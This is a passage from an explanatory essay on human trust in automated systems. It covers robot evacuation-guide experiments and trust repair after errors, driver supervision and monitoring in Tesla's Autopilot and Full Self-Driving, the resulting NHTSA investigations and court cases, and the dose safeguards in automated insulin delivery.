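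*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes maze experiments by the same researchers in which a single error also reduced trust. Participants chose whether to use a robot guide in one maze and again in a second. In a version presented as an emergency, with 129 participants, 29 of the 30 people who had followed a good guide used it again, compared with 31 of the 60 who had followed a bad one. In a version with a cash bonus for speed and 106 participants, the figures were 25 of 30 and 42 of 60, not a significant difference. Self-reported trust fell by 53 percent after a failure in both versions. Many people in the bonus version therefore kept using a robot they said they did not trust, some out of curiosity and some because they thought poor help was better than none.

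Participants' trust did not differ significantly between a bad guide that reached the exit late and one that stopped in the wrong place and never reached it. These failures are very different for someone in a fire, so the participants' trust had poor resolution. The researchers had tried other failures in pilot tests but dropped them because people did not recognise them as failures. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the right place.

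The robot's errors mattered much more in the simulations than in the smoky hallway. One likely reason is that the simulations made it obvious that people had a choice. In the maze experiments, researchers asked people directly whether they wanted the robot, and in the virtual office, the instructions told them they could take any path. Of the 149 people who did not follow the robot in the virtual office, 126 took the nearby marked exit, so they had evidently seen the sign. Few people in the real building saw the exit sign there.

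A robot's physical presence may also make people more compliant. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. They also suggest that stress narrows people's attention to the most obvious escape route. That might well happen in a real fire, but it does not easily explain the behavior of participants who said they had not felt in danger.

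Wagner's review describes a later simulation in which a robot offered to lead participants one way and, in some conditions, a crowd ran the other way. Without the crowd, 75 percent followed a robot that had made no mistakes and 60 percent followed one that had. With the crowd, those figures fell to 45 percent and less than 12 percent. The earlier mistake mattered more when people could see an alternative, which supports the idea that the participants at Georgia Tech ignored the robot's record partly because they had nothing to compare its directions with.

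The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023). The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in what seemed to be another study, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Across various conditions, about 95 percent of the 112 participants followed the robot. The set-up was similar to that of the original experiment. In the procedure described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), from the same research programme, the robot led each person to a room to read a paper, and an experimenter triggered the alarms four minutes after they sat down.

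In that procedure, however, the robot made no mistake on the way to the room. The newer work therefore supports the finding that people in a real building follow a guide robot, but provides little evidence about whether they still do so after seeing it fail. Wagner was involved in both projects, so this is not an independent replication. In his review, he reports "mixed results" from the team's attempts to confirm its simulation findings in physical experiments. He says such experiments are difficult because someone who panics in a convincing false emergency could be injured, an unconvincing one produces doubtful data, and news of the experiment spreads quickly on a campus.

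### Repairing trust after an error

Because the robot lost most of its followers after a single mistake in the simulations, the team also looked for ways to win them back. Researchers call this trust repair. Most study four kinds of message, which Esterwood and Robert (2022) define in *Having The Right Attitude*. An apology expresses regret. A denial rejects blame and often shifts it to someone else. An explanation gives the reason for the error, and a promise states an intention to do better. In a typical experiment, a robot makes a mistake, and then some participants receive one of these messages while others receive none. The researchers then compare how much each group trusts the robot or relies on it.

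The virtual office experiment tested apologies and promises at two moments. Some participants saw a message such as "I promise to be a better guide next time" in a speech bubble as soon as the robot reached the meeting room after its detour. Others saw a similar message during the emergency, while they were deciding where to go. The researchers recruited 480 people and analysed data from 319 of them. Each group that saw a speech bubble had between 25 and 41 people.

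When given straight after the detour, neither message significantly increased the number of people who followed the robot. Both did when given during the emergency, and about as many people then followed the robot as when it had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages did more than draw attention to the robot. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is more effective because it concerns a decision the person is already making, whereas "next time" may never come.

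The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because a direct comparison of the early and late versions found a significant difference only for the promise. The researchers also excluded the 29 percent of otherwise eligible participants who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results show how well a message works on people who take it in. Many people might not take it in during a real emergency.

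Other studies find that repair is usually partial. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies that included a group with no repair, and reports that apologies do not always work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44 percent of their lost trust when the task was delivering materials and 38 percent when it was gathering information. The researchers compared each person's trust before and after the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one.

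As a robot's failures accumulate, apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to restore people's belief in its ability and integrity. Esterwood and Robert studied repeated failures in *Three Strikes and You are Out!*, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes the research. Promises can also backfire, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler message. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes earlier findings that attempts to repair trust did not return it to its original level. It adds that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover between them.

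The kind of failure matters as well. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), an explanation that the partner had made an error restored people's view of its ability, benevolence and integrity. An explanation that it had acted by choice restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. Reacting differently to the two explanations seems sensible, since a partner that meant to do something may well do it again.

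### When repair makes trust less accurate

An apology does not make a robot better at finding the exit. If users had lowered their trust to match what the robot could do, an apology that raises it again makes their trust less accurate. Suppose a delivery robot goes to the wrong place on one trip in ten, each wrong trip causes a loss of 1,000, and a check costs 20 and catches every error. Checking is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of 100 per trip. A user who has just seen a mistake and puts the chance of another at one in ten will check. If an apology persuades the user that the chance is only one in a hundred, the check seems to save 10, less than its cost, so the user stops checking and is worse off by an average of 80 per trip.

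People can also overreact to a single error. If the same robot went wrong on only one trip in 200, a user who expected one error in ten would be checking it needlessly, and an apology that reassured them would help. Restoring trust without improving the robot is therefore not always harmful. But an unreliable robot could give the same apology, and it might be just as reassuring, so the apology doesn't help the user tell a good robot from a bad one.

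People may ask for little evidence before following a robot. In the virtual office experiment, one message during the emergency, "This exit is closer," made participants significantly more likely to follow the robot, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not try to confirm the claim. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) likewise found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when its directions differed from the movement of a crowd, and a false explanation might have the same effect.

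Defenders of trust repair can reply that some messages give people a good reason to trust a robot again. Wagner's slides include an apology that continues, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." This was scripted for the experiment, but if it were true, the robot would be less likely to fail and users would be right to trust it more. To justify renewed trust, a message has to give the true cause of the error and describe a remedy that works. If the cause is known but there is no remedy, an honest message should leave trust lower wherever the cause applies. For example, people should trust a robot less in smoke if its camera cannot see through it, but the same robot may still be a good guide to a meeting room.

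Some of the four kinds of message meet this standard better than others. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by Esterwood, describes researchers' view that explanations work by informing people, denials by misinforming them, and promises by encouraging them to forget. An explanation can therefore justify renewed trust if it is true, a denial only if the robot was not at fault, and a promise if something has changed that will help the robot keep it. An apology alone shows at most that the robot registered the error, which is some reason for trust because a device that detects its own mistakes is safer than one that doesn't.

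People seem to distinguish, at least in part, between an apology and evidence of competence. In the construction experiment, Naderi and colleagues found that most of the recovered trust appeared in answers to questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partially. This is somewhat reassuring, but an apology and a sad face gave participants no reason to raise those ratings at all. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people who were generally inclined to trust were also more receptive to apologies. Apologies may therefore work best on the people who are already most likely to trust a robot too much.

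Another remedy is compensation. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down, and compensation was the most effective way to restore their trust and their willingness to work with it again. Compensation does not make the next error less likely, but if users can count on it, the error will harm them less, so they would have reason to rely on the robot more even though it was no better at its job. This doesn't help with evacuation, because nothing can make up for being led into a fire.

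The reply has a practical weakness because users usually cannot check what a robot tells them about its camera. They have to rely on the designers to make it report causes accurately and claim a repair only after one has been made. A demonstration would be better evidence. For instance, a robot that had taken a wrong turn could redo the route correctly before anyone depended on it again.

Naderi and colleagues contrast repair with "trust dampening", which means lowering trust that is too high, for example by telling users about a robot's limits or showing how confident it is. After the Georgia Tech experiment, Robinette similarly said that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. This works only if the robot can detect that it has gone wrong, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot could not do. The timing of the warning may also matter. An experimenter told five of the Georgia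 Tech volunteers that their robot had broken down, and all five still followed it once the alarm sounded. If warnings work as promises did in the virtual office, the robot should give them while people are choosing an exit.

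## Cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises

A car with partial automation controls its own speed and steering. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which uses cameras to find the lane markings and keeps the car between them. On a clear motorway the driver may not need to steer or use the pedals for many minutes, but must still watch the road and take over at once if the car is about to make a mistake.

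The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Cruise control, which assists with one task, is level 1. Systems that handle both steering and speed under supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, are level 2. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it approaches its limits. Robotaxi passengers do not supervise the car at all. Tesla sells supervised cars and also runs a robotaxi service. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

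A level 3 car is supposed to detect when the driver needs to take over. A level 2 car may drive into a parked lorry without warning, so the driver is the only check. In the checking rule, d (the share of faults that the check catches) therefore depends on whether the driver is looking.

### A month with the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and MIT's AgeLab have lent cars to volunteers for a month at a time and filmed them driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a trial in which ten people drove a Volvo S90 with both adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were 17 times as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel, and more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. IIHS recalculated these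 figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video. It also dropped ten Range Rover drivers whose footage had not gone through the same validation.

Even a ratio of 17 can describe a rise from very rare to uncommon, and in a group of ten drivers, a couple of people can account for much of it. The comparison with cruise control is more informative. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) report in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the same drivers were no more disengaged with cruise control alone than when driving by hand. A driver who still has to steer has to keep looking at the road. However, only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they were familiar with both systems, which weakens the comparison.

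IIHS describes the change as drivers developing trust, but the cameras recorded reliance, and trust is only one possible cause of it. The drivers may also have been bored, or have learned how long the car would let them keep their hands off the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger trial with less clear results. Its 29 participants drove a 2017 Volvo S90 in three groups, with a software update between each group and the next. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but only because its drivers were distracted from the start, for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. IIHS had recruited that group from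 people who drove a lot on highways, and its researchers could not say whether the updates explained any of the differences.

### Trust after a malfunction

Two experiments in a German driving simulator, published in 2019, measured trust by questionnaire several times during a single drive. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated level 3 car overtook other traffic on its own. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and handed out a short questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the participants and brought itself to a safe stop. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre. A few manoeuvres later it was 5.99, not significantly different from the 5.72 among participants who had seen no malfunction.

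Trust also dipped after the first request to take over, then recovered. It fell again after a second request near the end and was still falling at the last measurement. It might have recovered later, or repeated requests may reduce trust more permanently.

In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also let these participants experience a safe stop during practice. The explanation did not significantly lower their initial trust, and their trust did not fall significantly when the malfunction occurred. Among participants who did not get the explanation, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered.

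The researchers conclude that makers should tell drivers about a system's limits early. This seems right, though the experiment shows only that the information kept trust steady, not that trust matched what the car could do. Someone who knows that the sensors have trouble with white trucks should trust the car less when one is ahead, and the questionnaires could not show whether anyone did. The participants also learned that the car stopped safely when it malfunctioned, so it was reasonable for their trust to recover quickly, but a level 2 car that misses an obstacle may not stop at all.

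Owners of real cars react in more varied ways. Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues, writing for the LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, analysed online forum threads in which Tesla drivers discussed times when Autopilot had not done what they expected. They sorted the drivers into three groups:

- Drivers with trust accepted that Autopilot was imperfect but felt they had learned how it would behave. Some trusted it more after these incidents than before.
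- Drivers with low trust kept using it but were less sure when it would go wrong. They stayed alert and found this stressful.
- Drivers with no trust switched it off, either in particular situations or altogether, and some regretted buying it.

All three groups had experienced similar incidents, so the incidents alone do not explain the differences. Koskinen and colleagues want makers to help the two less trusting groups gain confidence. But the anxious drivers may well have been the best supervisors, and the confident ones may have overestimated how well they could predict the car. Forum posts cannot settle this because they record how drivers felt, not how accurately they judged the system. They also leave out the many owners who never post and anyone who crashed but chose not to write about it.

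### How a car judges attention

A level 2 car needs a way to check whether the driver is supervising it. The older method is a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car shows a reminder, then gives louder and more prominent alerts. As a last resort, it slows to a stop and locks the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

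The same IIHS publication describes 14 people who used partial automation for the first time, in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. In a month, they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 ended with the driver being locked out of Autopilot.

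From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to answer the reminders, but video showed that they were getting worse at supervising. Around the time of each reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel, and they let go again sooner once the alert stopped. The escalation rate alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that supervision was improving. It is hard to blame the drivers entirely, because half the reminders told people who already had a hand on the wheel to put force on it.

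Crash data also show that drivers can satisfy the steering-wheel sensor without watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene had been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 65 miles per hour to travel about 230 metres. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds beforehand. Nine of these 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use.

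The newer method is a camera in the cabin that follows the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that this has been Tesla's main way of monitoring drivers since 2024. It catches drivers who nudge the wheel while reading a phone. But Tesla's manual states that the camera monitoring will not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

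Version 15 of Tesla's more advanced system, released to its first customers in November 2026, makes camera monitoring available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), also list less strict monitoring for drivers who choose the faster driving profiles. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a faster car travels farther during a glance of the same length.

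Even a perfect eye camera would measure only where a person is looking, and people can miss what they look at. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, read their GPS receiver every hour and still missed its warning. A driver can likewise stare at the road while thinking about something else, and neither kind of sensor detects that directly.

### The Autopilot crashes and the recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting stopped emergency vehicles. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three kinds. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid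 or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road on a wet or slippery surface. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

The accidental cases happened because the cruise control was designed to stay on when the driver pulled the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering. The car then held its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes closely, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

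NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard was visible before each frontal crash. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59 it was visible for more than ten. Among 135 incidents where records showed what the driver did, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

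The crash data leave out drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time, so a sample of crashes will include many inattentive drivers even if most drivers are attentive. The data also cannot be used to calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. The investigation does not show that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it.

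NHTSA's investigation shows how supervision failed in the cases where it did, and that drivers could do everything the car required of them while still failing to supervise it. NHTSA also called Tesla an outlier among carmakers because it paired weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on and allowed in many places. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

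In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, and fixed them with a software update. Digital Trends reports that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Its recall filing nevertheless conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes:

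- an optional setting under which overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows down noticeably
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly had to cut off
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models

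Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes since the recall and the results of NHTSA's own tests as the reasons. NHTSA had found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update. That number alone is weak evidence that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. To judge the number, NHTSA would need to know how far people had driven with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those mileages.

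NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was obscured. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 99 percent, had received the update, but this figure measures only delivery. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update made drivers more attentive.

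### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers through city junctions as well as along highways. It is still a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the company's shareholder meeting in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers.

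NHTSA has two inquiries into FSD. One, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations, mostly at intersections. The other, which NHTSA (2026) upgraded in March, examines whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras and alerts the driver early enough to respond. If FSD kept driving without detecting the problem, that would be a silent failure much like the ship's. Digital Trends reports that the inquiry involves 3.2 million vehicles and, citing Reuters, that nine crashes, one of them fatal, led to the upgrade.

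Tesla's own statistics are far more favourable. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged over 12 months, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Nobody has audited these numbers. Teslas driven by hand with the safety features on had one major collision per 2.0 million miles, so the advantage over a similar car is about threefold rather than ninefold. Senator Markey's office has argued that Tesla may be missing some of the worst crashes, because a car cannot send data if the crash destroys its transmitter.

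Even if Tesla's published figures are accurate, they measure the safety of the software and a supervising driver together. If drivers catch nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision, the software alone would have a major collision about every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than the average driver. If they catch only one in ten, the software alone would be nearly as safe as it is with supervision. The figures do not show what share of these errors drivers catch, so a driver who stops watching because of the safety record may be less safe than that record suggests.

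Drivers learn little from their own experience about how often the system will have a serious crash. At one major collision per 6 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one about every 500 years. Even if the rate were ten times higher, most owners would drive for decades without one. Similarly, Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that version 15's improvement is hard to notice on a single drive and appears only over millions of miles. Drivers can learn from minor errors, such as late braking or a missed turn, but those may not reliably predict the rare serious ones.

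Tesla's statements to drivers therefore matter a good deal, and they are inconsistent. The manual requires constant attention. But Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he answered that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A year later, he said Tesla was "very close" to letting people sleep until they arrived, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

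On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. If it was on and he was asleep, the cabin camera failed at its simplest task, which is to detect a sleeping driver.

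### Comparing the remedies

Reminders and lock-outs are meant to raise the share of hazards that drivers catch. The IIHS data suggest that reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but only the behaviour that the sensor measures. A camera is therefore a better basis for them than a torque sensor, though drivers will presumably learn what it detects too. Lock-outs had little effect on at least one person in the Tesla trial, who accounted for 12 of the 16 lock-outs. A week's suspension is a stronger deterrent than losing the system for one trip, but it depends on the same sensors. It also applies only to drivers the car has already caught, so it may miss the dangerous ones.

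Limiting where the system works reduces the number of hazards it meets without depending on anybody's attention. In about a quarter of the 106 crashes that NHTSA assessed in detail in 2022, the main factor appeared to be that the driver was using Autopilot where the manual warned of limitations, such as on minor roads or in rain or snow. A car's map and sensors can identify roughly what road it is on, so the system could be designed not to engage there. The recall instead required drivers to pay more attention in some of these places. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) found that most drivers in an earlier trial kept to suitable roads without being forced to, but some apparently did not. The drawbacks of a hard limit are that careful drivers lose the help too, and that drivers may feel too safe wherever the system does engage.

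Letting drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off may do as much to keep them engaged as adding another alarm. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched itself off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to systems that switch off are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a tricky situation. Shared steering gives drivers a reason to keep their hands on the wheel. It would also remove the cause of the accidental overrides.

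A system's name affects what drivers expect before they use it. NHTSA objected that "Autopilot" suggests a driver who is not in control, while other makers use words such as "assist" or "team". The argument is plausible, but NHTSA offers no measurement of how much a name changes behaviour. Europe may soon provide some evidence. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the name Full Self-Driving misleading, but kept the old name in the United States. The European version also monitors drivers more closely, so the effect of the name will be hard to isolate.

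Europe's stricter approach rests partly on a United Nations regulation that took effect in 2024 and covers driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for level 2 systems. The regulation makes several of these remedies conditions of approval. A car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not, and the maker must not mislead customers about what the system can do. The United States does not apply the regulation, and no US authority approves such software before release.

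TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after 18 months of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, and they get a strike for looking away during a manoeuvre. An authority tests every update and can refuse it. The system still lets drivers set a speed above the legal limit. Tesla had allowed up to 50 percent over the limit, but agreed with Germany to cap this at 10 percent.

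At least twelve EU countries now allow Tesla's assisted driving system. Member states may vote on approving it for the whole bloc on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour, though it had earlier refused to authorise the system as it stood.

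Testing before release can catch a bad warning design before anyone gets hurt, but it is less good at showing how drivers will behave after several weeks of use. To learn that, regulators need data from ordinary driving. NHTSA relies on such data, which arrives only after some of the crashes have happened.

### Who is responsible when supervision fails

In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

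In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and a further $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

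The case for holding drivers responsible starts with what they agreed to. Tesla's manual and on-screen warnings state that the driver must pay attention, and some of the forum users in Koskinen and colleagues' study thought this was enough to make the driver responsible. McGee could also have easily avoided his lapse by leaving his phone on the floor until the car had stopped. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The Chamber of Commerce adds that product liability law should not oblige makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according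 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The case against the maker is that it relied on drivers to keep paying attention while the car steered, which people cannot do for long. Laboratory experiments on complacency had pointed to this problem by the early 1990s, and the month-long trials show drivers' attention drifting on real roads, so a maker can foresee it. NHTSA holds that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. The comparison with other makers strengthens the case because it shows that designs less tempting to misuse were already on sale.

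NHTSA also observed that most drivers in the emergency-scene crashes had complied with the car's monitoring. But a torque sensor registers a hand on the wheel whether the driver is trying to concentrate or reading a message. Compliance therefore doesn't show that the drivers were doing their best, and it gave Tesla little basis for assuming that they were supervising.

The two arguments fit different lapses. People can keep a promise not to reach for a phone, but not a promise to stay as alert in the fiftieth uneventful hour as in the first, however sincerely they made it. On that view, the driver should bear most of the blame for a crash like McGee's, as the jury decided, and the maker should bear more of it when a driver with hands on the wheel fails to notice a parked fire engine. In practice the lapses overlap, because a driver who has grown complacent over months of use is more likely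 to think reaching for the phone is safe.

The driver's agreement to supervise also binds only the driver. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not accepted a warning or read a manual. Bystanders benefit when the danger is reduced by whichever party can do so at the lowest cost. That is often the maker, which can change the driver monitoring in every car at once.

Tesla's defenders reasonably argue that stricter monitoring of drivers produces more false alarms, and that drivers who tire of them may turn the system off. If Tesla's collision figures are even roughly right, some of those drivers would then be less safe, and so would people beside the road.

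## Automated insulin delivery: permission granted in stages

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it by injection or pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the body over the years and can lead within a day to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can lower glucose enough in an hour or two to make a person pass out. An automated insulin delivery system makes many of the dosing decisions for the user. Unlike a partially automated car, it can't depend on constant supervision, because it also has to work while the user is asleep.

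In automated insulin delivery, a sensor worn on the arm or abdomen estimates glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm predicts future glucose levels, and a pump delivers more or less insulin in response. Later readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats. The pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and in larger single doses, called boluses.

Most systems on sale are hybrids, which still need input from the user. Users choose a glucose target where the system allows it and switch on a special setting for exercise, which can make glucose fall. They also announce meals, usually by entering grams of carbohydrate. ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, advises users of most US systems to do this 10 to 15 minutes before eating, because insulin takes time to work. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that the term "artificial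 pancreas" can lead people to expect a system that needs nothing from them. NHTSA made a similar complaint about the name "Autopilot".

### What a false reading can do

Suppose a user's target is 110 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. If the sensor reads 200, the dose needed is (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. But if the true level is 130, the correct dose is 0.4 units, and 1.8 units would lower their glucose by 90, to 40, which is dangerously low. The pump cannot remove the extra 1.4 units. It can only stop the basal flow, and at one unit an hour it would need 84 minutes to withhold that much.

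Real systems therefore avoid giving the whole dose at once. AAPS, formerly AndroidAPS, is an open-source phone app that connects a sensor to a pump. According to its documentation, its automatic "micro-boluses" cannot exceed the smallest of three amounts: the basal insulin for a set period (30 minutes by default), half the insulin currently required, and the amount left under a cap on total active insulin in the body. With a basal rate of one unit an hour, the first dose in the example would be 0.5 units, which would lower glucose from 130 to 105, so the error would do no harm if the next reading were correct.

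The limits offer less protection if the sensor keeps reading 200. Allowing for the insulin already given, the next four doses would be 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 units, bringing the total to 1.7 units within 20 minutes. AAPS cuts the basal flow to zero for a while after micro-boluses, but that offsets only part of the excess. The cap on total insulin would stop runaway dosing but not an error of this size. Its recommended starting value is the average meal bolus plus three times the highest hourly basal rate. For someone who takes 5 units with a meal, that comes to 8 units, which is enough to lower glucose by 400.

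Other safeguards check for signs that the readings are wrong. AAPS stops adding insulin if it detects duplicate readings, because a failed sensor may repeat an old value. This check would miss false readings that keep changing plausibly, as the false positions on the Royal Majesty did. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G switches to a fixed rate if its algorithm has been delivering insulin at its maximum or minimum rate for too long, or if it detects that the sensor may be inaccurate. It then prompts the user for a blood glucose reading from a finger-prick.

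### The sensors that read low

Dose limits don't protect users from a sensor that reads too low, because the algorithm then gives too little insulin rather than too much. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors had this fault, which it traced to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and roughly half had already expired or been used. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and of seven deaths, all outside the United States.

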